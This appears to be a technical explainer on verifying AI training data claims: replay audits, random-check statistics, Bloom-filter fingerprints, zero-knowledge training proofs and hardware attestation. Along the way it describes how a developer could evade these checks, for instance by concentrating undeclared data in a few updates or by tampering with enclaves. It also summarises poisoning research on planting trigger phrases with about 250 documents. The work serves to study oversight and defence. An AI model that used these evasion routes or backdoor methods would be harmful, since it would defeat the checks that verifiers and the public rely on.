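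Hashing all the weights after every update would be too slow, so the program first shrinks them to a "sketch". Suppose a row of the model has just two weights, 3 and 5, and the program multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8. The sketch is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. Changing only one weight always changes the sketch, but changing both may not, since 7 and 2 also give 5.8. The real system applies many sets of multipliers to each row. If there are k sets, a change leaves the sketch the same only if it affects at least k + 1 weights in a row in exactly the right proportions, which training on an undeclared document would not do by accident.

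Because the multipliers are public, an attacker could try to find changes to a model that leave its sketch the same. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, searching for changes that would also alter its behaviour on chosen texts. The sketch detected all the attempts they report. They also gave an AI coding agent eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed, though one failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence about what a team of specialists could do.

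The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these experiments suggest. When the program repeats an update, it compares the sketches, the optimizer states and one randomly chosen weight. If an attacker found a change that affected neither the sketch nor the optimizer state, only the check of that one weight could reveal it. If 100 out of 100 million weights were altered, the program would detect the change in one out of a million re-runs.

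Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest on two graphics processors took up to 1.19 times as long as normal and needed up to 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, a week-long run could take a little over eight days. That seems acceptable for a developer that needs the evidence, but the largest commercial models have hundreds of times as many weights, and the overhead might be different for them.

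The verifier has to make several assumptions, most importantly that the developer cannot tamper with the checking program, even though the developer controls the computer it runs on. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code to hide its keys, and call the security of this an engineering assumption. The scrambling is probably secure enough against researchers competing on a public leaderboard, but a company with billions of dollars at stake could pay experts to reverse-engineer the program. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would be safer but much slower.

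The guarantee also covers only training after the first recorded weights, so it does not rule out that those weights came from a restricted model. For a model trained from scratch, the verifier could close this gap by requiring starting weights derived from the dataset's hashes, as Choi and colleagues propose.

Restricted data could also be inside the training program, so the system records the compiled program and measures its size. A small program can't hold a library of books, though it might hold a few pages. The verifier also has to treat an abandoned run as a failed one. Otherwise a developer could stop the run whenever the program was about to expose a false update, then try again. Large training runs often stop because of hardware faults, so the two sides would need to agree on how an honest developer may resume.

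### What checking 1% of the updates can catch

Suppose that repeating a false update always exposes it. If the program repeats each update with a probability of 1%, the chance of catching at least one of n false updates is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

For a single false update, that is 1%. It reaches about 50% with 69 false updates and 95% with 299.

Checkers can re-run a larger share of the steps in a short training run, but their chance of catching a bad step is still modest. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies the case where a customer pays another company to fine-tune a model. In a run of 200 steps, re-running 10 at random has a 5% chance of catching at least one bad step if there is one, 23% if there are five, and 41% if there are ten.

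They tried to improve on purely random checks by concentrating on suspicious steps, meaning those with an unusual loss or an unusually large change in the weights. When the trainer had used the wrong step size, 9 of the 15 bad steps were in the suspicious group, and in two tests the audit took 49% and 67% less time than one with purely random checks. When the trainer had skipped updates, only 1 of the 15 was in that group, and an audit in which the grouping didn't help took 38% longer than one with purely random checks. The trainer also supplies the loss and weight-change figures, and may be able to smooth them out. Purely random checks are therefore safer for verifying a claim of absence.

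The number of false updates a dishonest developer needs depends on its goal. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a trigger phrase in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker therefore doesn't need more poisoned documents for a bigger model, and they make up a smaller share of its training data.

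Whether random checks would catch 250 undeclared documents depends on how the developer distributes them:

| Undeclared documents per update | False updates | Caught when checking 1% | Caught when checking 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 92% | Almost always |
| 10 | 25 | 22% | 93% |
| 50 | 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 250 | 1 | 1% | 10% |

Liu and Sharma report that their system detects nearly all additions large enough to poison a model, even when it checks only 1% of the updates. But in their experiments they spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. A developer who knew about the random checks would put as much of it as possible into a few updates. In the GPT-2 experiment, a batch held 491,520 tokens, so 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would fill about half a batch. Packing them together might make the trigger less effective, because the model would have just one step to learn it.

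If a developer trains a model on a pirated novel, the claim that the training used nothing restricted is false, whatever effect the novel has on the model. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly a quarter of a batch of 500,000 tokens. If the novel appears in only one update, checking 1% of the updates would miss it 99 times out of 100.

A clean result limits how much undeclared text the developer could have used. If the verifier checks 1% of the updates and finds none false, it can be 95% confident that there were fewer than 299 false updates in total. At GPT-2's batch size, 299 batches of only undeclared text would hold about 147 million tokens, or some 1,100 novels. Larger models usually train on larger batches, which raises the limit. This kind of checking can therefore support a claim that the developer did not train on a large pirated library, but not a claim that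 it did not train on a particular book.

### Searching the record for a restricted text

Besides checking that the declared data is complete, the verifier must find out whether it contains anything restricted. Liu and Sharma's record lets the verifier do this without reading the dataset. The checking program slides a window of fixed length over each batch, one token at a time, and stores a fingerprint of the tokens in every window. A publisher can calculate fingerprints for its book in the same way and look for matches.

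Their public website stores these fingerprints in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally returns a false match but never misses an entry it contains. False matches are the better kind of error when checking a claim that something is absent, because they lead only to a closer look.

However, the search finds only exact copies of a window. If the window is 50 tokens long, changing one token in every 50 leaves no window intact, so a light edit can hide a copy from the search. A shorter window would catch more of the lightly edited copies, but would also match ordinary phrases that appear in thousands of unrelated texts.

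A verifier with access to the dataset could use near-duplicate searches and topic filters, which catch much more than exact matching. It would then use the training record only to confirm that the model was trained on that dataset. But developers are often unwilling to give that access. The protocol of Choi and colleagues requires the developer to show the verifier its training data, weights and code, all of which may be trade secrets. They suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust and letting only hashes leave it.

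Fingerprints reveal less than the data does, but anyone allowed to search them can still test a guess, so a competitor could find out whether a developer had trained on a particular newspaper's archive. Liu and Sharma say that when the verifier sees only the final model, their method can protect against undeclared data, but that protecting against a developer who falsely claims to have left a text out also requires access to the training data.

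### Reinforcement learning

Deriving the seed from the dataset works only if the whole dataset exists before training starts. A developer that trains in stages can calculate a new seed for each stage, provided each stage has enough data that nobody could try every possible order of it. But in reinforcement learning, which Cursor used for Composer 2, the model writes its own answers and learns from the scores they receive. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, since nobody can hash answers that the model has not yet written.

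A record of each update may be easier to adapt to other kinds of training. Liu and Sharma's system can handle any update that is a self-contained calculation, although their experiments covered only ordinary training on text. In principle, the checking program could store fingerprints of the model's answers as they come in and repeat some of the updates.

That would show which answers the developer trained on, but not what produced them. A developer could take answers from a restricted model and record them as its own model's. To rule this out, the checking program would also have to regenerate some of the answers using the recorded weights and random numbers.

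The scores are even harder to trace. If a restricted model graded the answers, the update contains only its grades, and a grade of 0.8 looks the same whichever model gave it. The verifier would also have to re-run the grading, so the developer would have to declare the grader and make it available.

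## Zero-knowledge proofs of a training run

A verifier who re-runs parts of a training run usually has to see the developer's data, weights and code. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, would make that unnecessary. For a training run, the statement might be that an agreed filter rejects nothing in the dataset with a certain hash, and that running a certain program on that dataset produced the weights with another hash. The verifier sees the hashes, the filter and the proof, but not the data or the weights.

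Researchers can produce zero-knowledge proofs for the training of small networks and for limited changes to larger ones. They so far have only a design for such a proof for a large language model trained from scratch.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

The prover first writes the calculation as a long list of equations, called constraints, that all its intermediate values must satisfy. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and there is a quick way to check a product. Suppose the prover states that

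(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 50)

where semicolons separate the rows. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 17 and 23. Multiplying the first matrix by those gives 63 and 143. The stated result multiplied by 1 and 2 also gives 63 and 143, so it passes. If the prover had written 23 instead of 22, the result would have started with 65. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications and the check only 300 million.

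Proof systems apply checks of this kind to values the prover has committed to, and mix in random numbers so that the answers reveal nothing about those values. For functions such as exponentials, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table agreed beforehand.

These checks need exact arithmetic, so proof systems calculate in a finite field, such as the remainders left when whole numbers are divided by a fixed prime. If the prime is 13, then 9 + 8 = 4. Nothing is rounded, and the order of additions doesn't matter. Graphics processors (GPUs) round their results, so the order can change the answer. If a GPU kept three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 would give 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) would give 1,010. The two sides of the matrix check add the numbers in different orders, so with rounding an honest prover would fail it.

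The usual solution is to convert the model to whole numbers, for instance by multiplying every weight by 65,536 and rounding. The proof then covers a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU normally performs. Over a long training run, small rounding differences lead to different final weights, so a developer who wants the proof to apply to the released model must release the whole-number version.

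This arithmetic is also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the numbers in many proof systems are about 256 bits long, while AI processors are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, which takes far more memory than the model does.

### A proof of exclusion, step by step

Before training, the developer builds a Merkle tree over its documents and publishes the root, together with hashes of the training program and the starting weights.

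The developer then proves that no training document is on a restricted list. The list's owner builds a second, sorted Merkle tree over the hashes of the restricted texts, and the developer proves that each document's hash falls between two neighbouring hashes in that tree. The verifier learns that this holds for every document without seeing the documents' hashes.

This step looks practical. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that following one path through a Merkle tree takes about 1,500 constraints, and that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion constraints per second. At that rate, proving two paths for each of a billion documents would take 50 minutes, plus the time to prove that the developer hashed the documents correctly.

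But a list of hashes can identify only exact copies. To exclude a whole topic, the developer would have to prove that a filter ran on every document, and the better filters are language models. DeepProve, which proves the output of small language models, handles at most 174 tokens per minute with GPT-2, according to Xia and colleagues' survey. At that rate, one server would need about 11,000 years for a trillion tokens. The survey also lists a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a much larger model on one H100 processor. At that rate, a thousand H100s would need about seven months for the same trillion tokens.

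Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose running the filter on a random sample of the dataset. If it flags nothing in 10,000 documents, the verifier can be 95% confident that the filter would flag less than about 0.03% of the whole dataset, which could still be about 300,000 documents in a dataset of a billion.

Finally, the developer has to link the dataset to the model. For each training step, it proves that every document in the batch has a path to the published root, that it calculated the update correctly, and that the step started from the weights the previous step produced. An outside random number has to determine the batches here too, to prevent forgery.

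If the developer proves every step, a single undeclared document breaks the chain, whereas partial re-runs could easily miss it.

### What working systems prove

Most existing systems prove one training step at a time. The figures below come from different hardware and security settings, so they indicate the scale of the overhead but can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Size of model (weights) | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
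|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | 10 million | One training step with 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | 10.1 million | One training step | 882 seconds |
| zkLLM | Up to 13 billion | One pass of 2,048 tokens through a finished model | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 3 to 13 billion | One fine-tuning step | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not reported | One fine-tuning step | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
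| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 13 billion | A finished model's score on chosen texts | 41 to 131 seconds |

The figure for zkDL comes from *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Even at one second per step, proving 100,000 training steps would take about 28 hours for a network with about a hundredth as many weights as a small modern language model.

zkLLM does not cover training at all. It proves that a model with committed weights produced a given output. That could still help with a claim of absence, because it can show a customer that the model answering a question is the one whose training the developer has proved.

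VeriLoRA covers fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a model with 7 billion weights, proving a training step took 38 seconds for 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048 tokens. Proving took 5,000 times as long as the step itself at the shorter length and 11,100 times as long at the longer one. One processor would need about three days to prove a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps at the longer length, which would be practical for an important model. But the proof would not cover how the original model was trained.

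*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to proving a claim about the training data. The developer commits to a manifest that lists the data's sources, licences and preprocessing, and sets a quota for each category. The proof shows that every batch came from the committed data and that no quota was exceeded. The system merges the proofs of all the steps into a single proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which takes less than 0.2 seconds to check. Converting the training to arithmetic suited to the proof made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

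A quota of zero for a category would amount to a claim that the training run used no data from that category. But the proof relies on the manifest's labels. If a developer lists a pirated novel as openly licensed text, the proof will still confirm that the developer kept to its quota for openly licensed text.

zkUnlearner, the system by Wang and colleagues, proves that a developer left named items out when it retrained a model. The developer commits to a table of bits, one for each piece of data, and the training program combines each piece with its bit. A 0 blanks the piece out and a 1 leaves it unchanged. The committed dataset stays the same, so the developer can't slip in new documents while removing old ones. The table can also blank out part of an item, such as the pixels that show a face, and it hides from other data owners which items the developer removed and how many. The developer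 still has to retrain the whole model and prove the retraining, so the cost limits the method to small models.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer prove how well a finished model predicts texts that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the model. Although the name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training for language models, the proof leaves out the training run and its data, which is why it is so fast. An auditor could use it for membership inference without seeing the weights, but a poor score on a restricted book would still be weak evidence that the book was not in the training data.

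A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces and checks it. Xia and colleagues tested a reworked version of zkLLM's public code and found that it did not tie the values of the weights to the statement it was proving, so it accepted a proof even after they had altered the weights. A verifier would have to inspect the checking program as carefully as the proof.

### A design for large training runs

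Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to extend such proofs to models with hundreds of billions of weights. They have not built their system. The design has four parts:

- **Commitments before training.** The developer publishes hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed description of the training procedure. The description itself stays secret, so the auditor does not learn the model's architecture.
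- **Hashes during training.** At every step, the developer's processors hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer and add the results to a public chain.
- **Observation of the network.** A device on the cables between servers hashes the messages that pass through. Without it, a developer could make up a consistent set of records for a run that never happened.
- **Random challenges.** The auditor commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it once the chain is final. The number determines which steps, layers and values the developer has to prove.

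When the auditor challenges a step, the developer loads the stored weights and repeats the step on ordinary GPUs. The developer then proves that the intermediate values match the published hashes and follow from one another. The proof covers the rounded arithmetic that the GPUs performed. The proof system splits each number into its sign, exponent and digits, all whole numbers, and checks that the GPUs rounded correctly. This takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition.

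The quick matrix check does not work with rounded numbers, so the proof instead recalculates randomly chosen entries of each matrix. If it recalculates 4,605 entries, the chance of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the matrix's entries is about 1 in 10²⁰. It would probably miss an error confined to a few entries.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate an overhead of 2% to 10% for a run the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and a budget of $100 million. Most of this overhead comes from making the training exactly repeatable. They measured that part at 1.6% to 8.2%, but on a model with 7 billion weights and only eight processors. Large runs often also split individual layers across processors, and the repeatable settings the researchers tested for that kind of communication reduced its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing new software to avoid this loss.

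Xia and colleagues mention an existing system that records intermediate values during fine-tuning and later repeats random parts of it in protected hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%, so the estimate of 2% to 10% may be optimistic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months, and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which computes the gradients, in a GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has done this even for a language model with a million weights, and if it is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

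Hardware errors are another problem. The researchers expect between 100 and 1,000 undetected errors in a run of this size. If each error falls in a different one of the run's 100,000 steps, an auditor who challenges 1,000 steps would hit between one and ten errors on average. The auditor needs a way to excuse these errors without also excusing deliberate ones.

### Why the cost estimates differ so much

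Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare their estimate with an earlier one by Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of such proofs at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. The new estimate is lower mainly because the developer would prove much less.

Proving one complete step of the 405-billion-weight model would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. These proofs would check only a sample of the entries in each matrix. Checking every entry would multiply the cost by roughly another 100,000, to more than a million times the cost of training. That is slightly higher than Baker and colleagues' estimate.

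Only ten of the proposed challenges cover a complete training step. The others cover a single operation, one layer or a few consecutive layers. All the challenges together would cost about $326,000. The overhead of 2% to 10% is therefore for spot checks, and nobody has found a way to prove a whole large run with so little overhead.

The spot check works well against widespread cheating. If 1% of the steps are false, 1,000 random challenges to complete steps would miss every false step only about once in 23,000 attempts. But if only one step in 100,000 is false, the same number of challenges would catch it 1% of the time. Re-running 1% of the updates gives about the same assurance. The new design's main advantage is that the developer can keep its data, weights and architecture secret.

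Training on undeclared data is easier to catch. If a developer trains on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps use documents outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks of the input expose this with 99% probability. With 10% more data, reaching the same probability takes 49 checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that claims about the content of the committed dataset need denser sampling.

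### What the proofs leave out

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion for each token. For these models, the developer would also have to commit to the router's choices and prove them, which makes it harder to match the network traffic with the training record.

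The design does not cover reinforcement learning either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with tasks that a fixed rule can grade, such as writing a program that passes its tests, because these don't need a second model for grading. They also leave training across several data centres for later. A developer of a current model could therefore use the design for only part of the model's training, if at all.

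The starting weights are another gap, as in Liu and Sharma's system. The developer commits to them, but the basic design doesn't prove they were random. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a possible extension that would prove where the weights came from, but it is not ready.

Even a perfect proof of every step covers only the run the developer committed to. A developer could prove that one model is clean while training another on restricted data in a different building. The developer would make no commitments for the second run, so there would be nothing to challenge. The device on the network cables would detect additional training steps on the machines it monitors, but not on any others.

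The secret model could also influence the clean one. The developer could have the secret model write a few million documents, add them to the dataset before committing to it, and then prove truthfully that none of them matches the restricted list and that training used only the committed dataset. To detect this, the verifier would need to know where each document came from, and the only record of that may be a manifest the developer wrote.

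## Reports signed by the hardware itself

Zero-knowledge proofs of training take so much computation partly because the verifier does not have to trust the developer's machines. A verifier who is willing to trust the maker of a processor can get evidence with much less computation. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs a program in isolation from the rest of the machine and can sign a report of what it ran. Checking such a report from a distance is called remote attestation.

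Cloud customers use these features to keep their data secret from the company whose computers they rent. A developer could use them to show what went into a model, but the developer may own the machine that signs the report.

### How a chip identifies itself and its software

Nvidia calls its version for AI processors confidential computing and has documented it only in outline. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on the H100 from patents, published driver code and intercepted messages. In simplified form, attestation has six steps:

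1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip. Every chip has a different key, which ordinary software cannot read. Nvidia also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, a program in its permanent memory checks Nvidia's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. The chip also measures the firmware, which means that it calculates a hash of it.
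3. The chip combines its secret with the measurements to create a second key for signing reports. Altered firmware would lead to a different key.
4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the chip has to include in its report. A developer therefore can't send an old report from before a change.
5. The chip returns a signed report with 64 measurements of its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate, checks with Nvidia that it has not revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

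This report covers the GPU but not the training program, which the server's main processor (CPU) starts and controls. Nvidia's system therefore works only with an Intel or AMD processor that has its own trusted execution environment and signs its own report. Such processors usually record a sequence of programs in a register that software can add to but not overwrite:

new value = H(old value ∘ H(next program))

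As before, H is a hash function and ∘ joins strings end to end. The final value depends on every program and the order in which they load, so a later program cannot erase the trace of an earlier one. A verifier who has copies of the agreed programs can calculate the value in advance and compare it with the one in the report.

### What Nvidia's current chips can attest

The H100 had large security gaps. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it encrypted neither its memory nor the links between GPUs, but the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says Blackwell can encrypt the links among at most eight GPUs.

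Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much protected mode slows one such server. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells this kind of computing. A training step for a model with 41 billion weights took 15.8 seconds in protected mode instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. The slowdown was 11% for a mixture-of-experts model and 24% for training with 8-bit numbers. Running a finished model took only 1% to 3% longer if the software was well configured. They assumed that protected mode was secure and did not test it.

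Even a 24% overhead is tiny compared with the thousandfold overheads of zero-knowledge proofs. But eight GPUs are far too few for a large training run. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, which would fill 256 eight-GPU servers. The protected mode also blocks direct transfers between a GPU's memory and the network, so the data has to go through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much that slows down training.

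Nvidia's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack and is in full production, according to Nvidia. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending the protection to the whole rack. A run with 2,048 GPUs would still need 29 racks. In a June talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented a method for several machines and listed the remaining problems. One problem is binding the separate parts into a single trusted system, so that nobody can pass off one machine's report as another's. Without this, a developer could train on an altered server and show the verifier the report of a clean one.

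Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup. The report shows which software had loaded by then, so anything the verifier concludes about later activity depends on what that software allows.

### From a positive report to a negative claim

A verifier who knows exactly which program ran can read its code and work out what it could not have done, even though no report could list everything the program did not do.

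Suppose a developer wants to train a small language model on two million openly licensed articles and prove to a publisher that it did not use the publisher's novels. The job fits on one eight-GPU server. Before training, the two sides agree on the training program. The developer builds a Merkle tree from the articles' hashes and publishes the root.

The program starts in the trusted execution environment and creates a signing key that never leaves it. The startup report includes the matching public key and the root of the list. The program then draws the starting weights from an agreed random seed. It hashes each file it receives, looks for the hash on the list, and stops if the hash is missing. When training ends, the program hashes the final weights and signs that hash together with the root.

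The publisher can now reason as follows. The agreed program ran, and it accepts only files on the list. If nothing else could write to the weights, they came from the listed articles alone. None of the novels is on the list, so the developer did not train this model on them. Each step needs an assumption:

| Step in the argument | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The report comes from a genuine server | Only the chips have their signing keys, and the makers certify only genuine chips | The developer signs an invented report |
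| The server ran the agreed program | The measurements cover all software that could affect the run | An unmeasured driver supplies extra text |
| The program used only listed files | It has no exploitable flaw, and no other input can carry text | A novel arrives inside a settings file |
| Training began with random weights | The program drew them itself from the agreed seed | The weights came from an earlier run on the novels |
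| Nothing else changed the weights | The isolation held until the end of the run | The machine's operator altered the weights in memory |
| The list contains none of the novels | Someone searched the articles for copies, including edited ones | An approved article reprints a chapter |
| The customer has this model | The hash of the delivered weights matches the signed one | The developer delivers a different model |

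The publisher can read the program and compare the final hashes, but it has to rely on the makers for the keys and the isolation. Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the H100's isolation, where some control information passes unprotected between the CPU and the GPU. They think someone who controls the server might use this to interfere somewhat with a program's execution, and they reported their findings to Nvidia.

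A developer could also change the weights by replacing a checkpoint, which the program has to reload from an ordinary disk after a crash. The program must therefore sign every checkpoint it saves and load only those it has signed.

For the last step in the table, *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) proposes that publishers sign their models and record the signatures in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Customers could then confirm that they downloaded the same model as everyone else. Publishers rarely sign models voluntarily. The paper cites research showing that they used an existing signing feature for fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

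If the assumptions hold, this is stronger evidence than most alternatives, because the program checks every file and would stop the run if it found a single unlisted novel. The program could also run a topic filter on every document, using a small fraction of the computation needed to prove the filtering cryptographically.

Attestation could also cover reinforcement learning, which most of the other methods cannot handle. A measured program could generate the answers, run a measured grader and train on the results, so the verifier would know where the answers and grades came from. But if the model practised using web search, the program would need an open network connection, and restricted text could enter through it.

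### Two prototypes

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a demonstration by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip already in most servers, to record hashes of the software as the machine starts. It adds hashes of the fine-tuning procedure, the data and the resulting weights, and produces a signed certificate that binds them together.

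Aguirre and Millet overstate the certificate's use when they write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and added no backdoor. Somebody still has to search the data for copyrighted text, and the pair concede that the project does not yet detect poisoned data, which could plant a backdoor. A Trusted Platform Module also doesn't isolate a running program the way a trusted execution environment does. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, only with public data and only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no outsider had audited it. Because it leaves out how the original model was trained, it could not have shown that a model had no restricted parent.

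*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies attestation to tests of a finished model. The developer sends its encrypted model to a trusted execution environment, and the auditor sends its encrypted test program and questions. Neither sees the other's material. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions. Customers who later use the model in another such environment receive a signed confirmation that their answer came from the model the auditor tested.

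Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on Amazon's version of the technology, which had no GPU. They used a model with 8 billion weights and asked it 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on the same number of unprotected processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The model also had to be compressed to fit, which probably contributed to its lower score on general knowledge (51.4%, compared with 58.9% on the GPU). They expected the overhead to fall to about 5 times on protected GPUs, but the measurements on Blackwell suggest it can be far lower.

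A low score on a quiz about a restricted topic is weak evidence that a model lacks that knowledge, even if the hardware signs the score. The same setup could be more useful for checking whether one model was derived from another. Both owners could load their encrypted models into one environment, which would compare them and release only the result, so neither owner would have to hand over secret weights. Schnabl and colleagues did not test this, and the environment would need enough memory for both models.

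### Snapshots saved by the chips

Attesting one training run doesn't reveal whether the developer did a second run on other machines. Shavit proposed in 2023 that every large AI chip keep evidence of what it was used for. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work and copy the model weights in the chip's memory to the owner's disks. It would store a hash of the copy in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to, or send a signed hash to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict it could load false weights just before each snapshot.

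The owner then has to produce a training transcript that accounts for each hash. If it can't, the verifier has found an undeclared run. A chip without any snapshots proves little by itself, so the verifier inspects a random selection. The chance that one inspected chip has a useful snapshot is

share of chips in the run × (1 − e^(−f × t))

where f is the average number of snapshots per day and t is the number of days. Shavit suggests one snapshot every ten days, which gives a 95% chance of at least one in a month. Suppose an owner with 100,000 chips secretly trains a model for a month and exceeds the permitted size by 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the speed of an H100, the excess would keep about 3.8% of the chips busy, so each inspected chip has a 3.6% chance of revealing it. The verifier would need to inspect about 63 chips a month, or some 770 a year, for a 90% chance of catching the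 run. For a run about 30 times smaller, the size of GPT-3's, Shavit calculates 24,300 inspections a year.

He estimates that 10 million faster chips worldwide would require 232,000 inspections a year for the larger run. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Shavit acknowledges that firmware cannot reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt, and that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. The snapshots therefore support claims only about the monitored chips. A snapshot contains only weights, so it can't directly reveal restricted data, which the verifier has to find in the transcript.

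### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Later proposals would add a second processor to each AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main one, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A "guarantee processor" sits with the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can record hashes of the training data and count the chip's operations. If someone breaks the seal, the processor erases its secret keys or permanently disables the chip.

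The count limits how much undeclared work the chips could have done. If they performed 10²⁵ operations and the declared runs account for 99% of them, at most 10²³ went into anything else. That is about a third of what training GPT-3 took, so the owner cannot have secretly trained a much larger model from scratch on those chips. But training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so 10²³ operations could train an existing model with 405 billion weights on another 41 billion tokens, the length of more than 300,000 novels. To rule out restricted data, the verifier would have to rely on the hashes.

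Nobody has built such a chip for AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. If the firms started now, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The guarantee processor's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and say that strong physical protection could take several years. It is not known how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a second processor.

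### Whom the verifier has to trust

For confidential computing on its GPUs, Nvidia makes the chip, signs the firmware, issues the certificates and publishes the reference values. Gu and colleagues point out that most of the firmware is closed-source, so outsiders cannot check what the approved measurements represent. A report signed by Nvidia's own hardware would give little assurance to the Chinese regulator that suspected a backdoor in the H20.

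Schnabl and colleagues reply that a developer can run the same audit on several makers' hardware and let each verifier choose which report to believe. This makes a result harder to fake but increases the risk of a leak, since breaking any one system would expose the model and the test questions. For a large training run, repeating everything on a second maker's chips would roughly double the cost. The designers of the guarantee processor suggest building it from open-source designs, which rival governments could inspect.

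An open design helps only if the factory built the chip to match it. A hidden circuit could leak the signing key or alter the weights after the measurements, and the report would show nothing wrong. Verifying that a model contains nothing restricted would thus depend on verifying that the chip contains nothing hidden, which inspectors can so far do only by destroying sample chips.

The most serious objection is probably that someone with physical access to the hardware can attack it. According to Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*, physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 raise doubts about the trusted execution environments of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. AMD (2025) responded that it planned no fix, because its technology is not meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such attacks out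 of scope.

That position is defensible for cloud computing, where the customer can choose a guarded data centre whose operator has a reputation to protect. It is much less reassuring when a developer signs reports about itself on its own machines, because the developer has all the time and access it needs to tamper with them. Shavit assumed in 2023 that a determined owner could defeat a chip's attestation. He relied on inspectors to find the damage, since most physical attacks leave marks that are very hard to hide, especially on a chip in tamper-evident packaging. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also argues for hardware that reveals tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than tamper-proof hardware.

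A developer could also train in a data centre run by a company with no stake in the result. The verifier would then have to trust that company's guards as well as the chipmakers, but the developer could not open the servers unnoticed.

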